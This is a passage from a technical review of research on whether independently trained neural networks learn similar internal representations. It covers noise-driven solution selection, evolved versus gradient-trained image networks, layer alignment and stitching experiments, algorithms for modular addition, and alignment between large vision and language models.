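| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Without weight decay, runs would not reliably share nearest neighbours | All 96 pairs agreed within the tolerance at 250,000 images |
| With momentum, small starting weights would work about as well as weight decay | They worked less well |
| Near gradient flow, a balanced or small start would make distances agree reliably | This happened in one of four combinations of start and sample size |

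The first failure gives some support to the expectation that networks learn similar representations, since these networks shared neighbours even without weight decay. Shi and colleagues had proved that an input keeps its k nearest neighbours if the gap between the distances to its k-th and (k+1)-th nearest neighbours is large enough to survive the stretching. But with k = 10, this guarantee covered at most 4.7% of the images, so it explains little of the agreement. The third failure shows that some differences remain after the linear layers are balanced, since distances in the representation still disagreed considerably more than those in the outputs.

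### Noise as a selection rule

Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a few random examples, and this noise can also favour one solution. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, give a detailed proof for networks of the form

f(x) = M₂ W_D ⋯ W₁ M₁ x

Training changes the matrices W₁ to W_D. M₁ and M₂ are arbitrary invertible matrices that stay fixed and stand for the earlier and later layers of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices, and one may receive Zx where the other receives x, for any invertible matrix Z. Under the proof's assumptions, every trained hidden layer of one network still matches every trained hidden layer of the other up to a rotation and an overall scale.

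The proof relies on earlier results that stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate η approximately minimizes

average loss + η × average squared length of the gradient

up to a constant factor in the second term. If many solutions have the lowest possible loss, the second term decides between them. Suppose there are two trained layers and no fixed matrices, and each label is a linear function of the input plus random noise ε. At any solution with the lowest loss, the second term is proportional to

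(average of ‖W₂ᵀε‖²) × (average of ‖x‖²) + (average of ‖ε‖²) × (average of ‖W₁x‖²)

The first product grows with the readout weights W₂ and the second with the representation W₁x, so doubling the representation and halving the readout weights shrinks the first product and enlarges the second. The best balance between them determines the similarity matrix, even though infinitely many other solutions have the same loss. If the noise is equally strong in every output, this balance gives Braun and colleagues' minimum representation-norm solutions, apart from the overall scale.

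Weight decay gives a different answer, because it penalizes the encoder's weights rather than the representation. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and vary equally. Network A receives (x₁, x₂), while network B receives (4x₁, x₂), as if someone had recorded the first quantity in smaller units. Both must output x₁ and x₂, and the label noise is equal in both outputs. Up to rotation, their representations are:

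| What selects the solution | Network A | Network B | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight weight decay | (x₁, x₂) | (2x₁, x₂) | 0.86 |
| Gradient noise | (x₁, x₂) | (1.71x₁, 1.71x₂) | 1 |

Shi and colleagues found that weight decay produces agreement, whereas Ziyin and Chuang list it among the things that destroy perfect alignment. These results are compatible because the geometry that weight decay selects depends on how the inputs are transformed. Shi and colleagues compared runs on the same kind of input, so weight decay selected the same geometry each time. Ziyin and Chuang allow the two networks to receive differently transformed inputs, so weight decay can select different geometries.

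### How far the proof reaches

The proof assumes that the label noise is independent of the input and affects every output direction. If a network could fit every label exactly, the gradient on every example would be zero and the second term would not favour any solution over another. The proof describes the minimum of the combined objective as η shrinks to zero, but does not show that training reaches it.

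Besides weight decay, Ziyin and Chuang describe several conditions that break perfect alignment:

- Gradient flow has no noise, so the result depends on the random start, as in Shi and colleagues' autoencoder.
- The two networks may have differently transformed labels. The proof allows transformed inputs but not transformed outputs.
- Training may stop at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at its lowest.
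- Each network's inputs may contain information that the other's lack, and the labels may depend on it.
- The aligned solution may lie in such a sharply curved part of the loss that steps of a finite size cannot settle there.

Photographs and captions normally differ in the information they contain, so the theorem does not imply that image and language networks will match perfectly.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) first presented the theorem in *Neural Thermodynamics*. They also trained pairs of six-layer networks on MNIST digits, applying a different random transformation to each network's inputs. Every layer of one network became aligned with every layer of the other, both in linear networks and in those with the tanh activation function. The tanh result goes beyond what the theorem proves, although the task is simple. Two vision transformers of different sizes also had positively aligned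 layers, but both were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so their similarity could have other causes.

The match between all layers also reflects how special the linear model is. Ziyin and Chuang explain that its intermediate layers do little meaningful computation, because they only rotate and rescale the representation. A nonlinear network that computes its answer in stages needs different layers to represent different things.

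Ziyin and colleagues argue that their mechanism differs from the three that Huh and colleagues proposed (capacity, many tasks and simplicity). They are right about capacity and many tasks. They exclude simplicity because all the solutions compute the same function, but one way of computing a function can be simpler than another. A preference for small gradients, which keeps both the representation and the readout weights small, seems close to the kind of simplicity Huh and colleagues had in mind.

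### Different objectives

Networks trained with different objectives can learn different geometry even when the random start and a lack of data have no influence. Shi and colleagues proved this for two contrastive objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss. InfoNCE trains the network to pick an input's true partner from several candidates. The spectral contrastive loss rewards a large inner product for true pairs and penalizes the squared inner products of unrelated pairs.

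Their model has a finite set of inputs, and the probability of a pair grows exponentially with an underlying similarity divided by a constant t, the temperature. The InfoNCE learner recovers this similarity from each pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), while the spectral learner represents the ratio inside the PMI's logarithm. If all vectors have length 1 and D is the squared distance between two inputs in the first learner, their squared distance in the second is

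2(1 − e^(−D/(2t)))

With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 in the InfoNCE learner become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96 in the spectral learner. The order is the same, so both learners give each point the same nearest neighbours and mKNN is 1. But the spectral learner compresses large distances, so CKA stays below 1 however much data there is. Lowering the temperature of the InfoNCE learner only rescales its distances. Two learners with the same objective do converge to the same distances.

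Shi and colleagues checked these predictions by computing the best solution for each of many samples. At sample sizes up to 2²⁸ (about 270 million examples), no pair of learners with different objectives put all the distances among eight test inputs in the same order. At 2³⁴ (about 17 billion), 94 of 96 pairs did. They had predicted that 90% would agree at about that size. The learners' geometries still differed at 2⁴⁰ examples, by the amount the theorem predicts.

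The pattern did not appear in trained image networks. With 500,000 CIFAR-5m images, all 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral networks disagreed even on nearest neighbours. If the theorem had described these networks, an increasing function would have converted one network's distances into the other's. After Shi and colleagues allowed for shifting and rescaling the distances, the best such function removed only 15% of the remaining difference. The theorem therefore clearly illustrates how objectives can matter, but it does not explain how these networks differed.

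### Gradient descent and open-ended evolution

The search method can affect the learned representation even when the target function is the same. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, uses pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring. A small network draws each image by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Visitors had no fixed target, and evolution could change a network's connections and activation functions as well as its weights.

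Kumar and colleagues took the network for one of the images, a skull, and converted it into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two networks' images look identical. Since the only inputs are pixel positions, each hidden unit's values also form an image, so the whole representation can be seen.

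In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's hidden units are disorganized, and symmetry appears only in the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull wink or open its mouth, while changing one in the trained network distorts the image in meaningless ways.

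Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured because it handles the two similar sides of the skull separately, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

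The trained network still looked disorganized when Kumar and colleagues examined its principal components, the directions in which the representation varies most, and when they changed its weights in random directions. This is reasonable evidence against the possibility that the network might have the same structure in different coordinates, which a rotation would reveal, although it depends on judging images by eye. The comparison is also between search methods rather than seeds, so it doesn't show whether two networks trained by gradient descent would be disorganized in the same way.

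Kumar and colleagues' evidence that large models have the same problem is weaker. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but made mistakes with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests separate mechanisms for the same operation. GPT-4 did not make these mistakes. They point out that better behaviour need not mean a better representation, but this also makes their hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone.

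### What made the evolved networks different

Evolution differed from gradient descent in several ways. Kumar and colleagues emphasize the order of discovery, because symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did. They also cite an experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to match fixed target images and produced larger networks than the original networks. This suggests that the lack of a fixed target mattered more than the algorithm.

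*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the Picbreeder process, replacing human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but its weights did not neatly control features such as the eyes or mouth. The comparison is uncertain, according to the paper, because the skulls differ and because evolving an architecture is different from training a fixed one.

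The wiring explains part of the difference. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the pattern of connections from an evolved network, randomized the remaining weights, and trained them by gradient descent (*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*). The hidden units became partly organized, and many were symmetric. In other experiments, removing duplicate units also made the representation more organized, but only at certain depths.

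Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights that could be changed slightly while leaving the image recognizable. Networks pruned with three standard methods scored 0 on all three test images, while those pruned with the team's own method scored above 0 on each. The score is imperfect because it also counts weights that hardly affect the image. But the networks had the same number of remaining weights, so the difference between pruning methods suggests that the choice of connections matters.

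A penalty can also lead gradient descent to a more regular representation, without evolution or a special wiring pattern. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to draw a butterfly and a second to compress the activity of the first network's hidden units. A penalty pushed the first network to keep that activity easy to compress. Its hidden units became visibly more regular than those of an ordinary network that drew nearly the same image.

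Sheppard and colleagues then applied the method to a small transformer that learned division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, the network fitted its training examples long before it could solve new ones. Adding the compression penalty cut the typical number of training steps needed to solve new examples to about a twelfth. This result extends the method beyond drawing pictures, but only to one small arithmetic task.

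Networks that draw the same image can also respond differently to further training. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks to change one part of an image and then change it back. Evolved networks preserved the rest of the image much better than conventionally trained ones, provided the changes suited the evolved networks' existing representation.

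Even training that favoured unified representations could produce different ones from the same data. Lehman and Stanley give the example of the function |x| between −1 and 1, which a network could represent as a single V shape or as part of a repeating triangular wave. Both capture the symmetry, but a small weight change might alter the slope of the V in one network and the frequency of the wave in the other.

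## Experiments on independently trained networks

Image networks that start from different random seeds usually learn similar early layers and less similar later ones, and most of this similarity appears during the first pass through the training data. But small networks trained on arithmetic can give the same answers using different features or even different algorithms. In these experiments, researchers train the networks themselves, so they can vary the seed, architecture, data or objective and see what changes.

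### Matching single units

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on ImageNet with the same architecture but different random seeds. All four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, Li and colleagues looked for the most strongly correlated unit in the same layer of another network.

| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 |
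|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A unit without a match may still carry information that the other network has. If one network uses six units to represent faces and the other uses five, a one-to-one pairing leaves one unit over. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. An average of 4.7 units gave a good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for the three later layers were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why. The experiment isolates the effect of the seed, but it does not show whether the later layers differed or the prediction method failed.

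### Whole layers and the effect of width

Kornblith and colleagues compared whole layers instead of units. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and checked whether each layer's closest match in another copy was the layer at the same position. It was in 99.3% of cases when they measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), 45.4% with linear regression, and 1.4% with mean canonical correlation. The CKA result shows that corresponding layers resemble each other more than they resemble other layers, but not that the resemblance is strong.

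Wider networks had more similar representations, and early layers needed less width than later ones to become similar. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 also resembled networks trained on CIFAR-100, but only in the early layers. Networks trained from different seeds agreed mostly in the directions of highest variance. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, two such networks shared only about ten directions, the same as the number of classes.

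Width can instead make independently trained networks less similar when data are scarce. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained residual networks (ResNets), which are convolutional networks with skip connections, at many widths and depths, with ten seeds for each. In the largest networks, a long block of successive layers had nearly the same representation. Such blocks also appeared in narrower networks trained on less data, so their cause seems to be capacity relative to data rather than size alone. Layers outside the block were fairly similar across seeds, but the blocks were highly dissimilar.

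Blocks may differ less than their CKA suggests. Inside a block, one direction accounts for most of the variance, and each layer passes it on to the next. Suppose two representations each have one direction with variance 100 and ten directions with variance 1. If the ten small directions match perfectly but the large ones are uncorrelated, CKA is 10/10,010, or about 0.001. Without the large directions, CKA would be 1. Nguyen and colleagues also found that removing some layers of a block caused little loss of accuracy.

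These results support Huh and colleagues' Capacity Hypothesis only if the data grow along with the network, a condition the hypothesis includes. Networks with similar accuracy can also compute different functions. Nguyen and colleagues compared 100 deep networks with 100 wide ones of the same average accuracy and found that the two groups' mistakes on individual images differed by much more than chance would produce.

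### Stitching networks together

Bansal and colleagues found much more agreement when they stitched networks together. They trained pairs of image networks, including several ResNets and a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 and joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other. The error rose by at most about three percentage points, whichever layer they cut at. The result was similar when the two networks shared no training images.

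Changing the training objective made only slightly more difference. Some of their ImageNet networks learned from labels, while others first learned a representation without labels and then trained a simple classifier on top. Stitching the two kinds together lowered accuracy by at most about five points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but stitching never lowered accuracy by more than three points.

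Both measures can be right, because appending 1,000 random numbers to a representation lowers CKA, but a connecting layer can discard them. Two representations can therefore have quite different geometry and still give a low penalty. The connecting layer may not even reproduce the usual representation, as Hernandez and colleagues suspected.

The labels mattered more in later layers. Bansal and colleagues trained some networks only to tell animals from objects, and others with 10% or 50% of the labels replaced by random ones. The first half of each network worked about as well in a standard ten-class network as that network's own first half. The first half of a network trained entirely on random labels did not.

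Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric score such as CKA cannot. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, though not the reverse. This fits the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which successful networks learn similar representations. The networks in these tests shared an architecture apart from their width, so the results provide little evidence about very different designs.

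### Reordering, rotating and stretching

Kapoor and colleagues measured how much a network's representation has to change to match another network's. They trained two ResNets and two VGG networks (an older convolutional design without skip connections) on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet. For each architecture and dataset, they compared a pair of networks with different seeds. They took the value at the centre of the image from each channel of a layer. They then fitted three kinds of map from one network to the other: a reordering of the channels, a rotation or reflection, and any linear map. The score is the correlation between the mapped values and the actual values, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation. Taking the value at a random position instead of the centre hardly changed the results.

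With all three maps, alignment fell with depth. Linear maps scored only slightly higher than rotations, so these pairs apparently did not differ by large stretches. Since a decoder could compensate for such stretches, something in training must limit them. The experiment doesn't show what does so, though weight decay limited them in Shi and colleagues' classifiers.

Agreement in the later layers was far from complete. Kapoor and colleagues describe alignment there as above 0.5, which must refer to the rotation and linear scores, because some reordering scores were much lower. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance, so in layers near that level the fitted maps could not recover much of one network's activity from the other's.

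Reordering alone gave scores between 0.20 and 0.83, depending on the layer and the network. To test whether these scores reflect a real correspondence between channels, Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one network and searched for the best reordering again. The rotation keeps all distances but mixes the channels.

| Network and training data | Lowest and highest layer score | After random rotation |
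|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.22, 0.69 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 0.25, 0.83 | 0.24, 0.83 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.28, 0.77 | 0.24, 0.66 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.27, 0.76 | 0.23, 0.68 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.20, 0.72 | 0.15, 0.58 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.23, 0.79 | 0.14, 0.74 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.29, 0.75 | 0.18, 0.60 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.29, 0.80 | 0.17, 0.56 |

The scores almost always fell after the rotation, which is evidence that the networks share individual channels as well as an overall shape. But most of each score remained, so a reordering score of 0.7 is much weaker evidence of matching channels than it appears. Only the drop is evidence of matching channels, and on CIFAR-100 it was often small.

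ReLU may explain why the channels match at all. Suppose a photograph of a cat gives the values (1, 0) and one of a dog gives (0, 1). Rotating by 45 degrees turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and a ReLU unit cannot output −0.71. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the only rotations or reflections that keep every non-negative vector non-negative are reorderings. But real representations don't include every non-negative vector. If the photographs gave (2, 1) and (1, 2), rotating by 10 degrees would leave all the values positive. The argument therefore works best for layers in which many units are often at zero.

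Vision transformers fit this explanation because their layers mostly lack ReLU, and a random rotation did not change their reordering scores. Otherwise, they behaved like the convolutional networks. Their alignment fell with depth, and rotations worked nearly as well as linear maps.

Kapoor and colleagues compared different architectures and found that layers at similar relative depths matched best, even under the strict test of matching channels. Architecture can still clearly affect the geometry of representations. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks on three simple tasks and found that the representations clustered by architecture under both CKA and a measure based on canonical correlations.

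### When the agreement appears

Kapoor and colleagues also compared the pairs after each of the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). Alignment under rotation rose sharply in the first epoch and then levelled off, while accuracy kept improving. They found the same pattern when they compared partly trained networks with a fully trained one, and when they trained networks without labels.

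Training hardly changed the alignment of the earliest layers and sometimes made them slightly less similar. They were already well aligned before training because an untrained early layer computes a nearly linear function of the image. Part of the high agreement in early layers therefore comes from their closeness to the input rather than from learning.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that image statistics, architecture and early training dynamics drive convergence more than the final solution to the task does. They present this as a challenge to Huh and colleagues' Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, and to the related idea that hard tasks force networks to learn similar representations because few solutions work.

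The timing does not cleanly separate these explanations. One epoch of ImageNet is more than a million photographs, enough for a network to learn a good deal about the task, and Kapoor and colleagues did not measure when within that epoch the alignment appeared. A network could also find features early on that suit many tasks, then spend the rest of training learning to use them. If images and architecture were enough, the network that Bansal and colleagues trained on random labels should have had compatible early layers. The networks trained without labels are better evidence for Kapoor and colleagues' view, although they still had a training objective. Kapoor and colleagues add that their measures may miss subtle changes later in training.

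Another limitation is that each architecture had only one pair of seeds per dataset. The experiment therefore cannot show how much alignment varies from one pair to the next, whereas the ten CIFAR-10 runs with two-dimensional embeddings could. The error bars for ordinary images show variation between rounds of cross-validation, not between pairs of seeds.

### Unfamiliar images

Networks that represent ordinary photographs similarly may represent unusual images differently. Kapoor and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with inverted colours or added noise. The early layers remained about as well aligned as they were on ordinary photographs, but the later layers diverged.

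Alignment was higher on the image sets that the networks classified more accurately. This relationship was weak in the early layers and grew stronger with depth. Bad distortion in an image could cause both low alignment and errors, so the relationship does not show that low alignment causes errors.

The divergence would be expected if training constrains later layers mainly on familiar inputs. An alignment score therefore measures how similar two networks are on a particular set of images, and networks that score high on ordinary photographs may not do so on silhouettes.

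### Two algorithms for addition

Alignment scores do not show how a network reaches its answer, but researchers have worked this out in detail for some small networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add whole numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on a circle but used the circle in different ways.

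An ordinary clock, which adds modulo 12, is easier to follow. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. It does this by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. For every pair of hours that add up to 1, the midpoint lies on the same line through the centre, at either 15 or 195 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, which corresponds to the answer 1. The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

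The two algorithms score each possible answer c as follows, where angles are in degrees:

Clock: cos(30(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(15(a − b))| × cos(30(a + b − c))

| Sum | Midpoint's direction | Midpoint's distance from centre | Clock's score for 1 | Pizza's score for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 15° | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 195° | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 15° | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |

Clock maps all three sums to the same point on the circle, while Pizza keeps them at different distances from the centre. Pizza fails completely for opposite hours such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close, so the network combines several circles that arrange the numbers differently. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, three gave 91.4%, and all six gave 100%.

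Zhong and colleagues identified the algorithms partly from these scores. When they isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Networks that use the two algorithms give the same answers, but their scores differ, so they compute different functions. They are therefore an example of equally accurate networks with different internals, rather than of one function with two representations.

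The data were the same throughout, so the choice of algorithm must come from the network and its training. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the networks could use attention, which can multiply inputs. Networks with little attention mostly learned Pizza, with a sharp transition to Clock as attention increased. Wider networks needed more attention to learn Clock. Changing the initialization could also change the algorithm.

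Many networks used neither algorithm. Among transformers that reached 100% accuracy on new sums, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

Whether Clock and Pizza count as different also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In the networks, each group of units similarly favours a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth one, and the correct answer is the number that all the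 groups' sets share. This similarity is more abstract than any that alignment scores measure.

### One algorithm with different features

Even networks that use the same algorithm can have unrelated representations. Suppose a second network also uses the Clock algorithm but places successive hours 150 degrees apart instead of 30. Then 10 is at 60 degrees and 3 is at 90, which add up to 150 degrees, the position of 1. In the first network the nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 11, and in the second they are 5 and 7. The mKNN (with k = 2) and the CKA between the two sets of points are both 0. No linear map predicts one set from the other.

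Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found that trained networks differ in this way. They studied seven groups, which are sets of operations one can combine, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two operations a and b, the network had to output their combination ab. They trained two architectures on each group, with four seeds each.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, all the networks used one general algorithm. It assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each operation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations:

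ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹. This sum is largest when c = ab, because ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹ is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is twice the Clock formula.

To check this, they removed parts of the scores from a network trained on the 120 reorderings. Keeping only the parts that the algorithm predicts lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the most important of those parts raised the loss from almost zero to 7.23, which is worse than random guessing. This is strong evidence for that network, but the evidence for the others comes from automated versions of similar tests.

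Every group has a fixed list of basic sets of matrices that a network can use, and networks trained with different seeds used different sets. For modular addition, these sets correspond to different spacings around the circle. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that their results support weak universality, in which networks share general principles, but not strong universality, in which they share features and circuits (the connections that process those features).

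Modular addition may be a special case, because nothing in the task favours a spacing of 30 degrees over one of 150. Photographs have no such symmetry, so networks trained on them may have fewer equally good options. But symmetry cannot fully explain why networks learn different solutions, because the options for the 120 reorderings are clearly unequal. The simplest option uses only the numbers 1 and −1 and cannot identify a reordering by itself, while others use 4×4 or larger matrices that can.

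Across 50 seeds on this group, most networks used two sets, usually the simplest one and a particular four-dimensional one, but some used others or more than two. Networks used that four-dimensional set more often than another of the same size, even though the other would have performed better for the same total size of weights. Across the groups, transformers consistently used fewer sets than the simpler architecture, despite having more parameters.

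## Do large pretrained models converge?

More capable pretrained models tend to share more nearest neighbours in their representations, even when one model processes images and the other text. But the agreement between image and language models is coarse, and researchers dispute whether the overall geometry of their representations is also becoming more alike. Much of the dispute is about measurement, because several of the main studies compare the same public models and reach different conclusions.

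### The original comparisons

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and data. They grouped the models by how many tasks each solved in a standard visual benchmark, and measured mKNN (the average share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common) within each group. Models that solved many tasks were more similar to one another than models that solved few.

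They then compared language models with vision models by giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and better vision models shared more with the language models. CLIP models, which learn from images and captions together, shared more neighbours with the language models than other vision models did, but they shared fewer after further training on ImageNet labels. Language models that aligned more closely with DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without labels, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

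Even so, mKNN reached only 0.16. With k = 10, an image and its caption therefore shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, whereas unrelated representations would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

### Correcting for width and depth

Larger models can look more similar for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Gröger and colleagues showed that the chance level of CKA, which compares whole similarity matrices, rises with layer width. Depth has a similar effect because Huh and colleagues reported the highest score among all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 40 give 1,600, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

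To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each image had a random partner. They recomputed the highest score over all layer pairs, and repeated this many times. If c is the level that only 5% of these scores exceed, then

calibrated score = (score − c) / (1 − c)

and any score below c counts as 0. Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.30 with some vision model and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger one has a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so an apparent rise becomes a slight fall.

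Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of models, each combining one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on the best rotation of one representation onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mKNN it stayed near 0.85. The same contrast appeared between video and language models, although mKNN rose clearly only for the larger video models.

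They concluded that models are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, a claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs showed no alignment after calibration, so distances did not converge even between close neighbours. They describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, because models with the same global geometry would also have the same neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 also still indicates a trend, though a weaker one.

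Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks might agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. In their model, each object has a few attributes from a long list, and its representation is roughly a sum of one direction per attribute. The attributes are the same for every network, but each network gives them its own directions and magnitudes. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and there is little noise, the inner product of two representations depends almost entirely on the attributes the two objects share.

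For example, suppose a cat and a dog are both animals and pets, while a wolf is an animal but wild. If a network gives every attribute a magnitude of 1, the cat's inner product is 2 with the dog and 1 with the wolf. If another network gives "animal" a magnitude of 2, the inner products are 5 and 4. The cat is closer to the dog than to the wolf in both networks, but the relative difference is much smaller in the second.

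Under this model, greater width could also make representations genuinely more similar. A wider layer has room for more directions that are nearly perpendicular, so attributes interfere less with one another. Bangachev and colleagues extracted attribute directions from 30 models and found that the directions were closer to perpendicular in wider layers. This effect can occur alongside the spurious increase in similarity that comes from a higher chance level.

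They also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. The pattern was consistent with noise that is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise. More training data may therefore bring representations together simply by making each one more precise.

### Larger test sets

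Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, which may include nothing very similar to the item in question. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the test with far more items. In a small collection, a photograph of a car and its caption may both have the same other car as their nearest neighbour because there are few alternatives. In a large one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the neighbours no longer match even though both are reasonable.

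For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap almost disappeared:

| Items to choose from | mKNN with k = 1 | mKNN with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Larger collections do not always have this effect. With 1 million or 15 million items, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let k grow to 1% of the collection. They conclude that images and text share broad categories but not fine detail, and that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found was also coarse.

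The relationship between ability and alignment followed the same pattern. With a million items and k = 10, better language models no longer aligned better with DINOv2, but the trend returned when k was 1% of the collection. The overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, so the models have something in common even at this scale. But their representations are clearly not identical, because identical representations would have the same neighbours at every scale.

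Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continued in newer models. They tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items and extended the line fitted to the models in Huh and colleagues' study. For newer models that outperformed all of Huh and colleagues' models on at least one benchmark, the result depended on how ability was measured. The trend partly continued for text prediction and common sense. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, however, the line predicted alignment less accurately than the newer models' average would have, and alignment seemed to have levelled off. The vision models in this test were all versions of DINOv2, so alignment might still rise if both kinds of model improved together.

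Part of the low overlap comes from the test, because an image can have many correct captions and a caption can fit many images. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions for each image, or more images for each caption, mKNN fell even though they counted any item from the same source as a match. They attribute this to a limitation of mKNN, not to a difference between the models.

Koepke and colleagues measured what the models do share using the ImageNet validation photographs and detailed captions of up to 500 words. They ranked the distances between all pairs of items in each model and correlated the two models' rankings, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Two vision models from different families had a correlation of about 0.82. Pairs of one vision and one language model scored only 51% to 58% as high as pairs of vision models, compared with 83% to 92% when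 measured by CKA. CKA gives most weight to a few directions in which the representations vary strongly. When the researchers kept only the top three directions, the correlation between the rankings was 0.75, but it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

These comparisons help with the question Huh and colleagues left open. If the gap were mostly noise, it should be about as large between two vision models, but it was much smaller. Missing information in short captions explains some of the gap, since longer captions improved agreement. But agreement stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between pairs of vision models.

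### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raised a different objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis. CKA covers all pairs of items and depends on how similar they are, whereas mKNN depends only on which items are neighbours. Because the two measures differ in both scale and distance, comparing them cannot show which is responsible for their different results.

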